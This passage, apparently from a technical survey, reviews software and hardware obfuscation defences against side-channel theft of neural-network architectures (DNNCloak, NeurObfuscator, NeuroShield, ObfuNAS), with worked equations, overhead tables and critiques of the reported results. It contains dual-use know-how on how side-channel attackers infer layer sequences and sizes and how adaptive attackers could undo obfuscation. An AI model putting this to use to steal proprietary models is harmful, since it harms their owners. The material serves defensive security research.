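An owner who cares about speed could prune the network without obfuscating it. In Che and Wang's test on VGG-16, pruning cut the protected network's memory cycles to 68% of what they had been. If pruning helped an unprotected network about as much, DNNCloak, at 86% of the original unprotected network's cycles, would be about 26% slower than pruning alone.

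The pruning gain may be partly due to the set-up. A 3 × 3 filter in the program takes 72 bytes, or 8 bytes per weight, and memory delivers data in 64-byte blocks, so pruning reduces a filter from two blocks to one. Deployed networks usually store weights in 4 bytes or fewer, so an unpruned filter would already fit in one block. AlexNet and LeNet, which mostly have 5 × 5 filters, gained much less from the format, and even with pruning they ended up 2% and 8% above the baseline.

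Little of this carries over to a GPU. Someone who buys or rents a GPU can't insert the address scrambler, the buffer and the circuit that decides what to keep in it between the processor and its memory. Kernel fusion keeps some intermediate results on the chip, but the compiler does that for speed, in the same places every time. Splitting is possible in software, but each part would generally become at least one kernel with its own launch time, and the GPU might have to load the filter again for each. Memory cycles are also a poor guide to latency on a GPU, where large convolutions are often limited by arithmetic, so the figure for a GPU could be higher or lower than 26%. Dummy accesses in pooling layers would be easy to add in software, but a co-located observer who can time kernels would still know how long the kernels in all the other layers take.

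## NeurObfuscator: eight changes that leave the output the same

An owner who can't add circuits to a GPU can still change the program that runs on it. Li and colleagues built NeurObfuscator, a tool that does this to a finished network, and present it as the first purely software defence against architecture theft. It may have been the first tested tool of this kind, but a patent application from the company Cryptography Research contains a similar idea. *Protection Of Neural Networks By Obfuscation Of Neural Network Architecture* (Marson, Hamburg and Handschuh, 2022) describes dummy operations, dummy nodes and whole dummy layers as protection against side channels, in software or hardware. The application became public in 2022 but goes back to a provisional filing of December 2020.

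NeurObfuscator makes eight kinds of change. Six alter the network's code by widening a layer, splitting it, adding zeros to its output, inserting a layer after it, inserting a layer beside it, or enlarging a convolution's window. The other two change kernel fusion and the schedule during compilation. Li and colleagues tested all eight on image classifiers in 2021, and the GPU timings below come from those tests.

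Several of the changes were originally used to save training time. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, copied a trained image classifier into a wider or deeper network that started out computing the same function, then trained the larger network further. A defender makes the same kind of copy but doesn't train it further.

### Widening a layer

Widening adds output channels to a convolution, or neurons to a fully connected layer. The new channels are copies of existing ones. The next layer reduces its weights on each copied channel, so that the copies together count for as much as the original did. If $W^{(i)}_{k,j}$ is the weight from input $k$ to neuron $j$ in layer $i$, the new weights are

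$$U^{(i)}_{k,j} = W^{(i)}_{k,g(j)} , \qquad U^{(i+1)}_{j,h} = \frac{W^{(i+1)}_{g(j),h}}{r(j)} .$$

Here $g(j)$ is the original neuron that neuron $j$ copies (each original counts as a copy of itself), and $r(j)$ is the number of neurons in the widened layer that copy $g(j)$.

A small linear network shows how this works. It has two inputs, a middle layer of three neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2 , \quad h_2 = x_1 - x_2 , \quad h_3 = 3x_1 - x_2 , \qquad y = h_1 + 2h_2 + 4h_3 .$$

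For inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the middle layer is $(3, 1, 5)$ and the output is $3 + 2 + 20 = 25$. To widen the middle layer, the owner adds a fourth neuron, $h_4 = 3x_1 - x_2$, and halves the outgoing weight of 4:

$$y = h_1 + 2h_2 + 2h_3 + 2h_4 = 3 + 2 + 10 + 10 = 25 .$$

Since $h_4$ equals $h_3$ for every input, the output is the same as before. The first layer now needs 8 multiplications instead of 6, and the second needs 4 instead of 3.

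An activation function between the layers keeps the copies equal because it acts on each neuron separately. Batch normalisation has its own scale and shift for each channel, and Chen and colleagues point out that a copied channel needs copies of these too, or it will no longer match its original. Where a network concatenates two layers, widening the first moves the channels of the second to new positions, so the weights applied to them have to move as well. In a residual network, which adds the outputs of two branches channel by channel, the owner must widen both branches in the same way.

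Li and colleagues allow fractional widening. For example, a factor of 1.25 widens a layer from 64 channels to 80 by duplicating 16 of the originals. Memory traffic grows by roughly a quarter in that layer and the next. The number of kernels stays the same, so widening changes the sizes an observer infers but has little effect on the inferred layer sequence.

### Splitting a layer

Layer splitting, which Li and colleagues call branching, computes one layer as several smaller ones and combines the results. The owner can split the layer by its output channels or its input channels.

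To split by output channel, the owner gives half of a convolution's output channels to one set of weights, $U$, and the other half to another, $V$. Each part reads the whole input $X$, and a concatenation puts the halves back together:

$$W * X = \mathrm{Concat}(U * X,\; V * X) .$$

In a split by input channel, each part reads half of the input and produces an unfinished version of the entire output. Adding the two versions gives the result:

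$$W * X = U * X_1 + V * X_2 .$$

(Li and colleagues print $X$ in both terms here, but explain that each part takes only its own half.)

The small network can be split both ways. After widening, its middle layer has four neurons. One kernel computes $(h_1, h_2) = (3, 1)$, a second computes $(h_3, h_4) = (5, 5)$, and concatenating them gives $(3, 1, 5, 5)$. The output layer can then be split by input. Its first part computes $3 + 2 \cdot 1 = 5$, its second computes $2 \cdot 5 + 2 \cdot 5 = 20$, and the sum is 25 again. The original network had two linear layers, with 6 and 3 multiplications. An observer now sees four, with 4, 4, 2 and 2 multiplications, plus a concatenation and an addition.

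Splitting by output halves the weights and output of each part, but each part still needs the whole input, so the GPU may have to load it twice. Splitting by input halves the input and weights of each part, but each part still writes a full-sized output. The activation also has to wait until the two outputs have been added. If they are 5 and −3, applying ReLU to the sum gives 2, while applying it to each output before adding gives 5. A split by output has no such restriction, so each part can include its own ReLU in the same kernel.

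Li and colleagues use equal splits into two or four parts, though unequal splits would also work. A split adds kernels and makes each one smaller, so it affects both the layer sequence and the inferred sizes. It can also make a plain stack of layers look like a network with parallel branches.

All this algebra assumes exact arithmetic. A GPU rounds after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a result. This rarely changes a classifier's prediction, but an owner who tests the obfuscated network should expect its outputs to match the original's very closely, not bit for bit.

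### Inserting layers: deepening and skipping

Deepening inserts an extra layer after an existing one and sets its weights so that the values pass through unchanged:

$$\varphi(U * \varphi(W * X)) = \varphi(W * X) ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the activation function. For a fully connected layer, $U$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a convolution with a window of $k_1$ by $k_2$, the weight at position $(a, b)$ in the window, from input channel $d$ to output channel $m$, is

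$$U_{a,b,d,m} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \frac{k_1 - 1}{2},\; b = \frac{k_2 - 1}{2} \text{ and } d = m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

counting positions from zero. Each output channel therefore copies the centre of the window from the input channel with the same number. The formula as Li and colleagues print it has the 0 and the 1 the other way round, apparently by mistake. With a 1 × 1 window and three channels holding 5, 2 and 1, the printed version would add up the other two channels each time and produce 3, 6 and 7.

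The equation for deepening holds only if applying the activation twice gives the same result as applying it once. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) calls such activations idempotent. ReLU is idempotent because it sets negative values to zero and leaves all others unchanged, so a second application has no effect. The sigmoid is not, since it turns 0 into 0.5 and a second application turns 0.5 into about 0.62. GELU, which is common in transformers, is not idempotent either. An owner can avoid the problem by leaving out the activation after the inserted layer, but this puts two linear operations in a row, which a compiler can merge more easily.

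Batch normalisation isn't idempotent either. If it doubles a value and adds 1, then 3 becomes 7 the first time and 15 the second. Li and colleagues therefore put the inserted convolution before the normalisation. In the usual order of convolution, normalisation and ReLU, the new convolution must directly follow the old one, because a ReLU between them would erase negative values before they reached the normalisation. Chen and colleagues instead gave the inserted layer its own normalisation, with a scale and shift that undo the normalisation's effect, and ran training data through the network to find those values. Someone obfuscating a finished network wouldn't need the data, because batch normalisation uses stored statistics during inference and they can choose statistics that leave every value unchanged.

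Skipping inserts a layer beside the existing path instead of on it. A convolution whose weights are all zero reads the layer's output, and the network adds its result back:

$$X + U * X = X \quad \text{for } U = 0 .$$

This works with any activation in the original layer. The inserted convolution must have no bias, and any activation on the side path must map zero to zero, which rules out the sigmoid. To an observer, the extra convolution and addition look like part of a residual block.

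Both changes add a convolution to the trace, so they mainly affect the layer sequence. Li and colleagues prefer a 1 × 1 window for deepening because it needs the fewest multiplications. *Path-Level Network Transformation for Efficient Architecture Search* (2018) lists other convolutions that can start as the identity, including those with 3 × 3, 7 × 1 and 1 × 7 windows. Varying the window would make inserted layers harder to recognise, but a 3 × 3 identity takes nine times as many multiplications as a 1 × 1 identity.

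### Larger windows and additions of zero

Two of the changes add work to an existing layer without adding a layer or a channel. Li and colleagues call one of them kernel widening, where "kernel" means the convolution's window and not a routine on the GPU. The owner surrounds the window with a border of zero weights and the input with a border of zeros. A window $K$ wide becomes $K + 2$ wide, and the input height grows from $IH$ to $IH + 2$, which leaves the output height as it was:

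$$\left\lfloor \frac{(IH + 2) + 2P - (K + 2)}{S} \right\rfloor + 1 = \left\lfloor \frac{IH + 2P - K}{S} \right\rfloor + 1 .$$

The new weights don't change the output, but the GPU still multiplies by them. Enlarging a filter from 1 × 1 to 3 × 3 takes nine times as many multiplications, and going from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 takes 2.8 times as many. The GPU kernel runs longer and loads more weights, so an observer may infer the wrong filter size.

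Dummy addition creates an array of zeros in the shape of a layer's output and adds it to that output one or more times. TVM fuses the additions into the layer before them, so the observer sees a convolution that accesses the cache more often than it otherwise would, with no extra kernel. Dummy addition fails for convolutions that TVM computes with the Winograd method, a shortcut for small windows that runs as a series of kernels. The additions come too late in the series to affect the earlier kernels, and in Li and colleagues' test they didn't change the inferred sizes.

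### Fusion in both directions

Compilers fuse operations for speed, but fusion also hides some operations from an observer. When TVM merges a batch normalisation or a ReLU into a convolution, the observer sees no separate kernel for the merged operation.

With selective fusion, the owner sets how many operations may be fused with each convolution. At a limit of zero, the convolution runs alone, and normalisation and ReLU run as separate kernels. The output stays the same because the same operations run in the same order. The trace gets longer, while the convolution's kernel gets shorter and moves less data, which can also make the inferred sizes wrong.

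How much this misleads an attacker depends on the attacker's training data. Li and colleagues trained their predictors on networks in which TVM had normally fused these operations, so a separate ReLU was unusual in that data. DeepSniffer was trained on traces in which normalisation and ReLU had their own kernels, so an unfused network would resemble its training data. Unfusing would also restore the separate ReLU kernels, whose memory traffic Hu and colleagues used to work out layer sizes. Forbidding fusion may therefore confuse one attacker while helping another, and it slows the network in both cases.

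Fusing more than usual has the opposite effect. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks*, note that most compilers merge a complex operation, such as a convolution, only with the simple element-by-element operations that follow it. Their tool, NeuroShield, modifies TVM to fuse several complex operations, up to a set limit, as long as each one passes its result to only one other operation. A convolution, a ReLU and a second convolution can then become one routine. If that routine ran as one GPU kernel, an observer would measure a single duration for both convolutions and wouldn't see data pass between them through memory.

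But this kind of fusion doesn't always save time. Zhong and colleagues warn that very complex routines are harder for the compiler to optimise and can slow inference. Two convolutions are especially hard to combine because each output of the second depends on a window of outputs from the first, so the kernel has to keep those outputs on the chip or compute some of them more than once.

Zhong and colleagues tested NeuroShield against an attacker who holds the compiled program and can run it step by step. The attack recovered 98.5% of operations from programs protected by general-purpose obfuscators. With NeuroShield, it recovered 3.03% for three image classifiers and 47.18% for three models they class as language models, including a protein model. Two of those three were transformers, so the results provide some recent evidence beyond image classifiers. But NeuroShield combines wider fusion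 with two other techniques, and the attacker reads code instead of measuring side channels, so the results don't establish what wider fusion would hide from a co-located observer.

### Modified schedules

When Li and colleagues repeatedly tuned a network with TVM, the schedule stayed the same, and the cycles, memory reads and cache use barely changed. The tuner looks for the fastest schedule on a given GPU, so there is little reason for the schedule to vary between runs. This counts against an earlier proposal to use TVM compilation as a defence in itself, which assumed that automatic tuning would scramble the trace.

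Tuning also makes repeated layers easier to recognise. VGG-19 has 16 convolutions but only nine distinct shapes. In the experiments of *NNReArch* on a programmable chip, TVM gave every convolution of the same shape the same schedule, so an attacker who had identified one could quickly recognise the others. Assigning different schedules to the repeated layers increased the number of combinations an attacker had to try from 62,559 to 169,712 and made the convolutions take 3.06% longer. The gain is modest, since at one attempt per second the attacker would need two days instead of 17 hours.

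NeurObfuscator changes the schedule after tuning. In one example, the tuner factored a dimension of 128 into tile sizes of 4, 8 and 4. NeurObfuscator forces one of the three numbers to be 1 and makes the others as equal as possible, which gives 1, 8 and 16. The GPU still does the same calculations but groups them differently, which changes the duration, cache use and sometimes the memory traffic. Li and colleagues tried three such modifications on one convolution. One altered the trace with little overhead, while another greatly increased the running time and the reads from memory. The owner therefore has to measure each modified schedule before using it. The chosen schedule is fixed, so every inference leaves the same altered trace.

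Tiles also affect how much time widening adds. If a kernel handles 64 channels per tile, a layer with 65 needs a second, almost empty tile and could take nearly as long as one with 128. A compiler can choose smaller tiles, but some channel counts can be split in very few ways. If the tile sizes have to multiply to the number of channels, as they multiply to 128 in the example, 80 channels can become 5 × 4 × 4 or 1 × 8 × 10, while 67, a prime, can only be 67 × 1. The chip in *NNReArch* has fixed blocks of 16 channels and fills incomplete blocks with dummy channels, so even a colour image with three channels occupies a whole block. On that chip, 65 channels would take as long as 80, and an observer who counted blocks couldn't tell them apart. Li and colleagues don't report GPU times for odd channel counts, but the widening they single out as most worthwhile, from 64 to 80, adds 16 channels.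 Owners would do well to stay with round numbers such as 80.

### What each change costs

Li and colleagues used single convolutions of various sizes to test the changes aimed at the layer sequence. The last column below shows the extra time per added operator.

| Change to one convolution | Operators added | Extra time | Extra time per added operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split in two by output | 1 convolution, 1 concatenation | 21–27% | 11–14% |
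| Split in four by output | 3 convolutions, 1 concatenation | 38–49% | 10–12% |
| No fusion | 1 batch normalisation, 1 ReLU | 14–15% | 7–8% |
| Deepening, 1 × 1 window | 1 convolution | 39–89% | 39–89% |
| Skipping | 1 convolution | 70–130% | 70–130% |

Splitting and unfusing add less overhead than deepening and skipping because they mostly rearrange work the network already has to do, while deepening and skipping add new work. The 1 × 1 identity convolution used for deepening does only a ninth of the multiplications of a 3 × 3 convolution with equal numbers of input and output channels. Its overhead is larger than that ratio suggests, because the GPU still has to launch another kernel and read and write every value in the feature map. Skipping also requires an addition.

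These percentages apply to one operator, not the whole network. If a convolution takes 5% of a network's running time, splitting it in four increases the total by about 2% to 2.5%. An owner with a small latency budget can therefore alter only a few layers, and NeurObfuscator uses an automated search to choose them.

Li and colleagues tested the changes aimed at layer sizes on a convolution with 3 input and 64 output channels, followed by one from VGG-19 with 64 input and 128 output channels. The attacker had to infer the second convolution's channel counts. The last column gives the DER of an attacker who read the altered network's channel counts perfectly but didn't know they had changed.

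| Change | Extra time | Measured DER | DER of a perfect reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution widened from 64 to 80 channels | 4% | 1.20 | 0.25 |
| First convolution's window enlarged from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 | 5% | 0.88 | 0 |
| Two additions of zero after the first convolution | 4% | 0.42 | 0 |
| Modified schedule, best of 100 random trials | 1% | above 1.0 | 0 |

The measured errors are much larger than the changes themselves can explain. Widening raises the number of channels by a quarter, which accounts for a DER of 0.25. The other three changes leave the number of channels the same, so all of their measured error comes from running the predictor on kernels unlike those it was trained on. The predictor estimated only channels, so extra time caused by a larger window was likely to show up as a wrong channel count. An adaptive attacker could train on enlarged windows, added zeros and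 modified schedules, and might then make far fewer mistakes. Schedule modification has the best ratio of error to latency in the table, but it is also one of the changes that depend most on the attacker not having trained on them.

A stronger defence would give two different layers the same trace, so that training couldn't separate them. *NNReArch* demonstrates this with two convolutions that have the same window size and need the same number of multiplications. One has 256 input and 256 output channels on a 14 × 14 feature map, and the other has 128 and 128 on a 28 × 28 map. Using a different schedule for each and adding pauses of about 0.35 milliseconds made their electromagnetic traces indistinguishable by inspection, though they weren't tested against a trained predictor. Disguising 8 of VGG-19's 16 convolutions in this way made the convolutions take 15.4% longer. These results again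 come from a programmable chip, not a GPU.

### What a compiler might remove

Most of these changes deliberately add useless work, which compilers are partly designed to remove. Li and colleagues' additions survived compilation by TVM as they had configured it in 2021. The inserted convolutions took time to run, and the additions of zero altered the trace. Another compiler, or a later version of TVM, might remove them.

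Of the simplifications that Li and colleagues list for TVM, computing constants in advance does not undo the obfuscation. It works only when every value in an expression is known beforehand, and a layer's input changes with each image. Removing repeated calculations could undo a split if the owner doubles a layer's width by copying every channel, then separates the originals from the copies. The two halves are then the same convolution on the same input, and a compiler that detected that their weights were equal would compute it only once. The owner can avoid this by mixing originals and copies in each part.

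Other compilers may have rules that target the dummy operations more directly. The simplest would replace $x + 0$ with $x$, although a very cautious compiler would keep the addition because in floating-point arithmetic −0 + 0 gives 0, not −0. A compiler could also check for layers whose weights are all zero or form an identity matrix, and delete them. More generally, if two convolutions have no activation between them, a compiler can multiply their weights together in advance and run one convolution instead. This works for a layer inserted before batch normalisation, but not for one inserted after a ReLU. A compiler that merged parallel convolutions reading the same input would undo a split by output.

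The owner can make dummy operations harder to recognise. If the program loads the zeros and identity weights as ordinary inputs when it runs, the compiler doesn't know their values and can't simplify them, though it also loses the chance to optimise around weights it would otherwise know. Marson and colleagues suggest hiding a zero inside a formula. Their example is

$$\ln(e^x + 1) - x - \ln(1 + e^{-x}) ,$$

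which equals zero for every $x$. A compiler would need to know the rules of logarithms to remove it. But in single precision, the usual format for 32-bit numbers, $e^x$ exceeds the largest representable value once $x$ passes about 88. The formula then gives infinity, so the owner has to keep $x$ within a safe range. Marson and colleagues also describe a node that always outputs the same non-zero constant, for which the next node compensates in its bias. That survives a search for zeros, though not a compiler that can work out that the output never changes.

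NeuroShield keeps fake operations in a program differently. It records the range of values that a chosen neuron takes on the training data, then puts the real operation in a branch that runs when the neuron's value is within that range and fake operations in branches that run when it is outside. A compiler can't delete the fake operations because they might run. The method isn't strictly function-preserving, since an unusual input can trigger a fake operation. On ESM, the protein model, test accuracy fell from 89.31% to 85.96%. The method also does little against a side-channel observer, because a fake operation that almost never runs leaves almost nothing to measure. NeurObfuscator's dummy layers alter the trace only because the GPU runs them at every inference.

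## NeurObfuscator: the search for a cheap combination and its results

NeurObfuscator uses a genetic algorithm to choose which layers to change and how. This search method keeps a pool of candidates, combines the better ones, randomly alters the results and discards the worst. Li and colleagues run one search to disguise the layer sequence, using splitting, selective fusion, deepening and skipping. They run another to disguise layer sizes, using widening, larger windows, additions of zero and modified schedules. Splitting and fusion also affect sizes, but leaving them out of the second search makes it shorter.

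### One generation at a time

A candidate is a set of lists, one for each kind of change, and each list has one entry per layer of the original network. If the splitting list for a six-layer network is (1, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1), the second layer runs in four parts, the fifth in two, and the rest stay whole. The lists stay the same length, so the tool can't split a part again or insert a layer after an inserted one. Each original layer can gain at most one deepening layer and one skipping layer.

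The tool first profiles the original network on the target GPU to get its normal latency. It then fills 16 candidates with random settings and repeats the following steps:

1. It applies each candidate's settings to the network, compiles the result and runs it on the target GPU, while a profiler records the trace and the latency.
2. Simulated attackers infer a layer sequence from the trace. The tool works out their average LER and combines it with the latency into a score.
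3. The better-scoring half of the candidates become parents.
4. In crossover, the tool cuts the lists of two parents at a random point and joins the start of one to the end of the other. For example, (1, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 4), cut in the middle, give (1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 4).
5. In mutation, it adds random noise to the new settings and rounds them to allowed values.
6. It scores the new candidates, adds them to the pool and removes the lowest scorers.

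The scores level off after about 20 generations. The noise starts with a standard deviation of 8, which halves every four generations. For a setting that can only be 0 or 1, the initial noise turns a 0 into a 1 about 47% of the time, so the first few generations are close to random sampling. In the last four generations, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the chance of turning a 0 into a 1 falls to about 16%.

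The tool tries at most a few hundred combinations, a tiny fraction of those possible. A convolution can stay whole or run in two or four parts, split by input or by output, which makes five options. Deepening, skipping and fusion each at least double that number, giving 40 or more options per layer and about $10^{27}$ combinations for 17 convolutions. Each result Li and colleagues report is an average over three searches.

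### A score that also penalises speed

Li and colleagues want the highest average LER for which the latency $T$ stays within the budget, $T < (1+B)\,T^*$. Here $T^*$ is the original latency and $B$ is the budget, for instance 0.02 for 2%. A genetic algorithm needs a single number for each candidate, so they replace the limit with a penalty:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{LER}_i}{\epsilon + \left(\dfrac{T - (1+B)\,T^*}{T^*}\right)^2}$$

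The numerator is the average LER over $N$ simulated attackers. The squared term grows as the latency moves away from the budget, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Take a network that normally needs 10 ms, a budget of 10%, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.001. Candidate A takes 11 ms, exactly on budget, and has an average LER of 1.5. Candidate B takes 10.5 ms and has an LER of 2.0. Their scores are

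$$R_A = \frac{1.5}{0.001} = 1500 , \qquad R_B = \frac{2.0}{0.001 + 0.05^2} \approx 571 .$$

Candidate B is faster and misleads the attackers more, but it gets the lower score because squaring penalises time under the budget as much as time over it. If B took 11.5 ms, its score would still be 571. An owner who adapts the tool should penalise only latency above the budget.

The budget is also a target that candidates can exceed. With the same $\epsilon$ and a 2% budget, a candidate that adds 3% loses only 9% of its score, so a slightly higher LER would make up for the overrun.

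### The simulated attackers

Li and colleagues trained the attackers on the two sets of 6,000 random image classifiers described earlier, one of CIFAR-10 networks on a GTX 1660 and the other of ImageNet networks on an RTX 3090. They used four fifths of each set for training and the rest for validation. For each input size, they trained 15 sequence predictors similar to DeepSniffer's, in five sizes for each of the three levels of observer. To infer layer sizes, they trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on about 50,000 traces of single convolutions.

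The traces came from Nsight Compute, which replays each kernel to measure it accurately. An owner has to collect traces and train the predictors once for each new device. Ahmadi and colleagues criticise this dependence on hardware profiling, which would be especially inconvenient for a company whose software runs on many different GPUs.

### ResNet-18: 44 edits for 2%

The tests, all from 2021, cover seven image classifiers and no transformers. VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 ran on the GTX 1660, and VGG-19, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 on the RTX 3090. The best-known result is for ResNet-18, which reached an LER of 2.44 with a latency overhead of 2%. Li and colleagues translate that LER into 44 edits.

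The LER rose more slowly than the budget because the search first uses the effective changes that add the least overhead. Ahmadi and colleagues put ResNet-18's LER at about 3 for a 5% overhead, so two and a half times the budget raised the LER by only about a quarter. Networks with fewer layers also tend to have higher LERs. Li and colleagues found high LERs for the two small VGG networks and low ones for ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, which they attribute to the LER being divided by the number of layers. The same 44 edits on a 34-layer network would give an LER of 1.3.

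The 2% figure is hard to reconcile with the time that the individual changes add. An LER of 2.44 and 44 edits imply a true sequence of 18 layers. Edit distance can't exceed the length of the longer sequence, so the inferred sequences must have had at least 44 layers on average, or 26 more than the original. Splitting a convolution into four adds three convolutions and increases that layer's time by 38% to 49%, or 13% to 16% per added convolution. Most of ResNet-18's convolutions need about the same number of multiplications, because the network doubles its channels each time it halves the width and height of its feature maps. If each takes about 6% of the running time, every added convolution increases the total by 0.8% to 1%, so a 2% increase allows for two.

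To fit 26 added convolutions into 2%, each split layer would have to take only about 0.5% to 0.6% of the network's time. This estimate is rough because small layers can leave much of an RTX 3090 idle, so splitting them might add less time than it did in the single-layer tests. But the gap between two convolutions and 26 is large enough to suggest that many of the 44 edits are misreadings by the predictors, not layers that the tool added.

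### A changed architecture or a misled predictor

Both could raise the LER. Let $L^*$ be the original layer sequence, $L'$ the sequence that the obfuscated network really has, and $L$ the one that the attacker infers. Edit distances obey

$$ED(L, L^*) \le ED(L, L') + ED(L', L^*) .$$

The first term on the right is the attacker's error in reading the obfuscated network, and the second is the change the tool made. If the attacker's predictor were perfect, only the second term would remain. Li and colleagues report the left side, which doesn't show how much each term contributes.

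Better training can remove misreadings but not a real change. All the predictors were trained on unobfuscated networks, and several results suggest that misreading was a large part of the LER.

Selective fusion is the clearest case of obfuscation causing the predictors to misread kernels. It exposes batch normalisation and ReLU as separate kernels, which belong to none of the four layer types that the predictors can output. A correct prediction would skip these kernels and leave the LER unchanged, so any increase it causes in the LER comes from misreading. When Li and colleagues allowed only one kind of change at a time, with a 2% budget on the CIFAR-10 networks, selective fusion and splitting produced the highest LERs.

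A predictor's misreadings can also add layers to the inferred sequence without adding running time. A convolution that TVM computes with the Winograd method runs as several kernels, which the predictor has to learn to count as one layer. An unfamiliar kernel nearby could make it count them as more than one.

Predictors with access to time and memory traffic made few errors on random ImageNet networks, but they did poorly on the unobfuscated VGG-19, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, as did those with time alone. Li and colleagues therefore used only three predictors for these networks, all of which had access to cache counters and a near-zero LER before obfuscation. This was reasonable, since a predictor that fails on the original network can't be used to measure what obfuscation adds, but it means that the 2.44 is based on three predictors rather than 15. The poor results also show that a predictor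 trained on random networks can easily fail on a different kind of network. Such failures aren't inevitable, since Hu and colleagues also trained on random networks and made few errors on VGG-16 and ResNet-34.

To test compiler tuning as a defence, Mindgard compiled models with zero to 500 tuning trials and ran DeepSniffer on their traces. Every version of a model has the same architecture, so any extra error comes from DeepSniffer misreading the trace.

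Li and colleagues also reported the LER of the same predictors that had guided the search. The search tries hundreds of candidates and keeps those that most mislead these predictors, so some of the selected candidates may exploit the predictors' quirks. Averaging over several predictors helps, but the three used for ResNet-18 were trained on the same traces and differed only in size. A fairer test would train new predictors on other random networks and use them only once, on the finished result. Ahmadi and colleagues object to optimising for LER at all, because a defence tuned to one attack's score might not stop another attack. When they ran NeurObfuscator on an RTX 2080 Ti, they measured an average LER of 0.64 on four CIFAR-10 classifiers, with latency up by 37%.

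### Layer sizes: 64 and 128 become 207 and 93

Li and colleagues ran the second search, for layer sizes, on one VGG-19 convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels. They used the same score, with DER in place of LER.

| Latency budget | Inferred input channels | Inferred output channels | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 128 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 177 | 91 | 2.05 |
| 2% | 207 | 93 | 2.51 |
| 5% | 225 | 92 | 2.80 |
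| 10% | 176 | 319 | 3.24 |
| 20% | 141 | 413 | 3.43 |

A 1% latency budget achieves 60% of the DER that a 20% budget does. Raising the budget from 1% to 2% adds 0.46 to the DER, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.19. By this measure, an owner has little reason to accept more than 1% or 2% extra latency per layer.

The budget in this test is a share of the layer's time, not the network's. Arizona State University's licensing office lists the result beside the ResNet-18 one in Skysong Innovations' *Full-stack Obfuscation Tool to Mitigate Neural Architecture Stealing*, both under a 2% latency overhead. The two results come from separate searches, one on a whole network and the other on a single convolution, so 2% is not the total overhead of achieving both in one network.

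These figures also show more directly that the predictors make errors in interpreting the trace. None of the four changes in the second search can remove a channel, so the obfuscated layer had at least 128 output channels, and the inferred value of 93 must be wrong. The inferred 207 input channels can't be real either. To produce them, the tool would have had to more than triple the width of the previous convolution, which would also have more than tripled the multiplications in this one and exceeded the 2% budget. Almost all of the 2.51 is therefore prediction error, as it was when Li and colleagues tested the changes individually.

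Even an attacker who hadn't retrained might notice that something was wrong, because designers rarely choose 207 or 93 channels. The attack also inferred the number of input channels twice, once as the output of the first convolution and once as the input of the second, and Li and colleagues averaged the two when they differed. The two have to match in a real network, so an attacker who saw them differ would know that at least one was wrong, but not what the true number was.

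### What the tests leave out

Li and colleagues report latency but not throughput at larger batch sizes, which matters for a server that processes many images together. A larger batch could raise or lower the relative overhead. Launching a kernel takes about as long for 32 images as for one, so the extra launches would take up a smaller share of the total time. But splitting a layer by output can make the GPU load the input more than once, and that traffic grows with the batch. TVM tunes its schedules for a particular input shape, so the owner would probably have to repeat the search for each batch size.

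Owners should also time the finished network from start to end. Adding up kernel durations from a profiler leaves out the short gaps between kernels, and every added kernel creates another gap.

The tests included neither a real co-located observer nor an adaptive attacker. The tool's source code is public, so an adaptive attacker could use it to obfuscate thousands of random networks, record their traces and train a new predictor on them. This should remove much of the misreading and reveal the architecture of the obfuscated network. The attacker would still have to work out the original architecture from it. Ahmadi and colleagues later attempted this step with their NeuroUnlock attack, but even they trained their trace-reading predictor only on unobfuscated networks.

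The tests also don't measure how useful the stolen architecture would be to an attacker. Li and colleagues left it to future work to measure the accuracy of a model trained with the obfuscated architecture and the success of adversarial examples developed on it. Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022), in *ObfuNAS*, argue against maximising only the difference from the original, because a very different architecture can train to the same accuracy or better. In that case, a competitor who only wanted a good classifier would not need to undo the obfuscation.

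## ObfuNAS: what a thief gains by training the obfuscated network

An obfuscated network still has to work, because its owner runs it. A thief who extracts it perfectly therefore gets a usable design and can train it without noticing the obfuscation. Zhou and colleagues designed ObfuNAS in 2022 to address this problem.

*NAS-Bench-101* (Ying et al., 2019) is a public table of accuracies for about 423,000 small image classifier architectures, each trained several times on CIFAR-10, so that researchers can look up a result instead of training a network. In their example, Zhou and colleagues took an architecture from this table with an accuracy of 77.2% and changed it to look as different as possible. The new architecture trained to 93.02%, so a thief who stole it would get a model almost 16 points more accurate than the owner's.

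Few networks would improve that much. Lopes, Degardin and Alexandre (2023), in *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?*, found that accuracies in NAS-Bench-101 cluster near the top of the range, so a network at 77.2% is unusually weak and almost any large change would probably improve it. Nobody would need to steal such a network, since the benchmark lists many better architectures for free. But the objection doesn't depend on such a large gain, because a thief who only matches the owner's accuracy has succeeded.

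Che and Wang raised a similar objection to NeurObfuscator in the same year, arguing that the obfuscated network, which computes the same function as the original, becomes a new target for the same attack. But stolen obfuscated networks don't always train well. Ahmadi and colleagues found that a VGG-11 obfuscated with NeurObfuscator failed to converge.

### Searching for the architecture that trains worst

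NeurObfuscator looks for the version of a network that seems most different from the original. ObfuNAS looks for the version that would give a thief the lowest accuracy, within a limit on computation:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_i \in \Omega} \mathcal{L}(W_{\pi_i}; X_{val}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{FLOPs}(\pi_i) < \tau .$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of obfuscated versions that function-preserving changes can produce, and $W_{\pi_i}$ are the weights a thief would get by training version $\pi_i$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the trained network does on validation images $X_{val}$. FLOPs are floating-point operations per inference, and $\tau$ is the most FLOPs the owner will accept.

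Zhou and colleagues assume that the thief reads the running network's architecture without error, including its connections and activation functions, and trains networks as well as the owner does. ObfuNAS therefore doesn't depend on predictors misreading the trace, whereas much of NeurObfuscator's LER seemed to.

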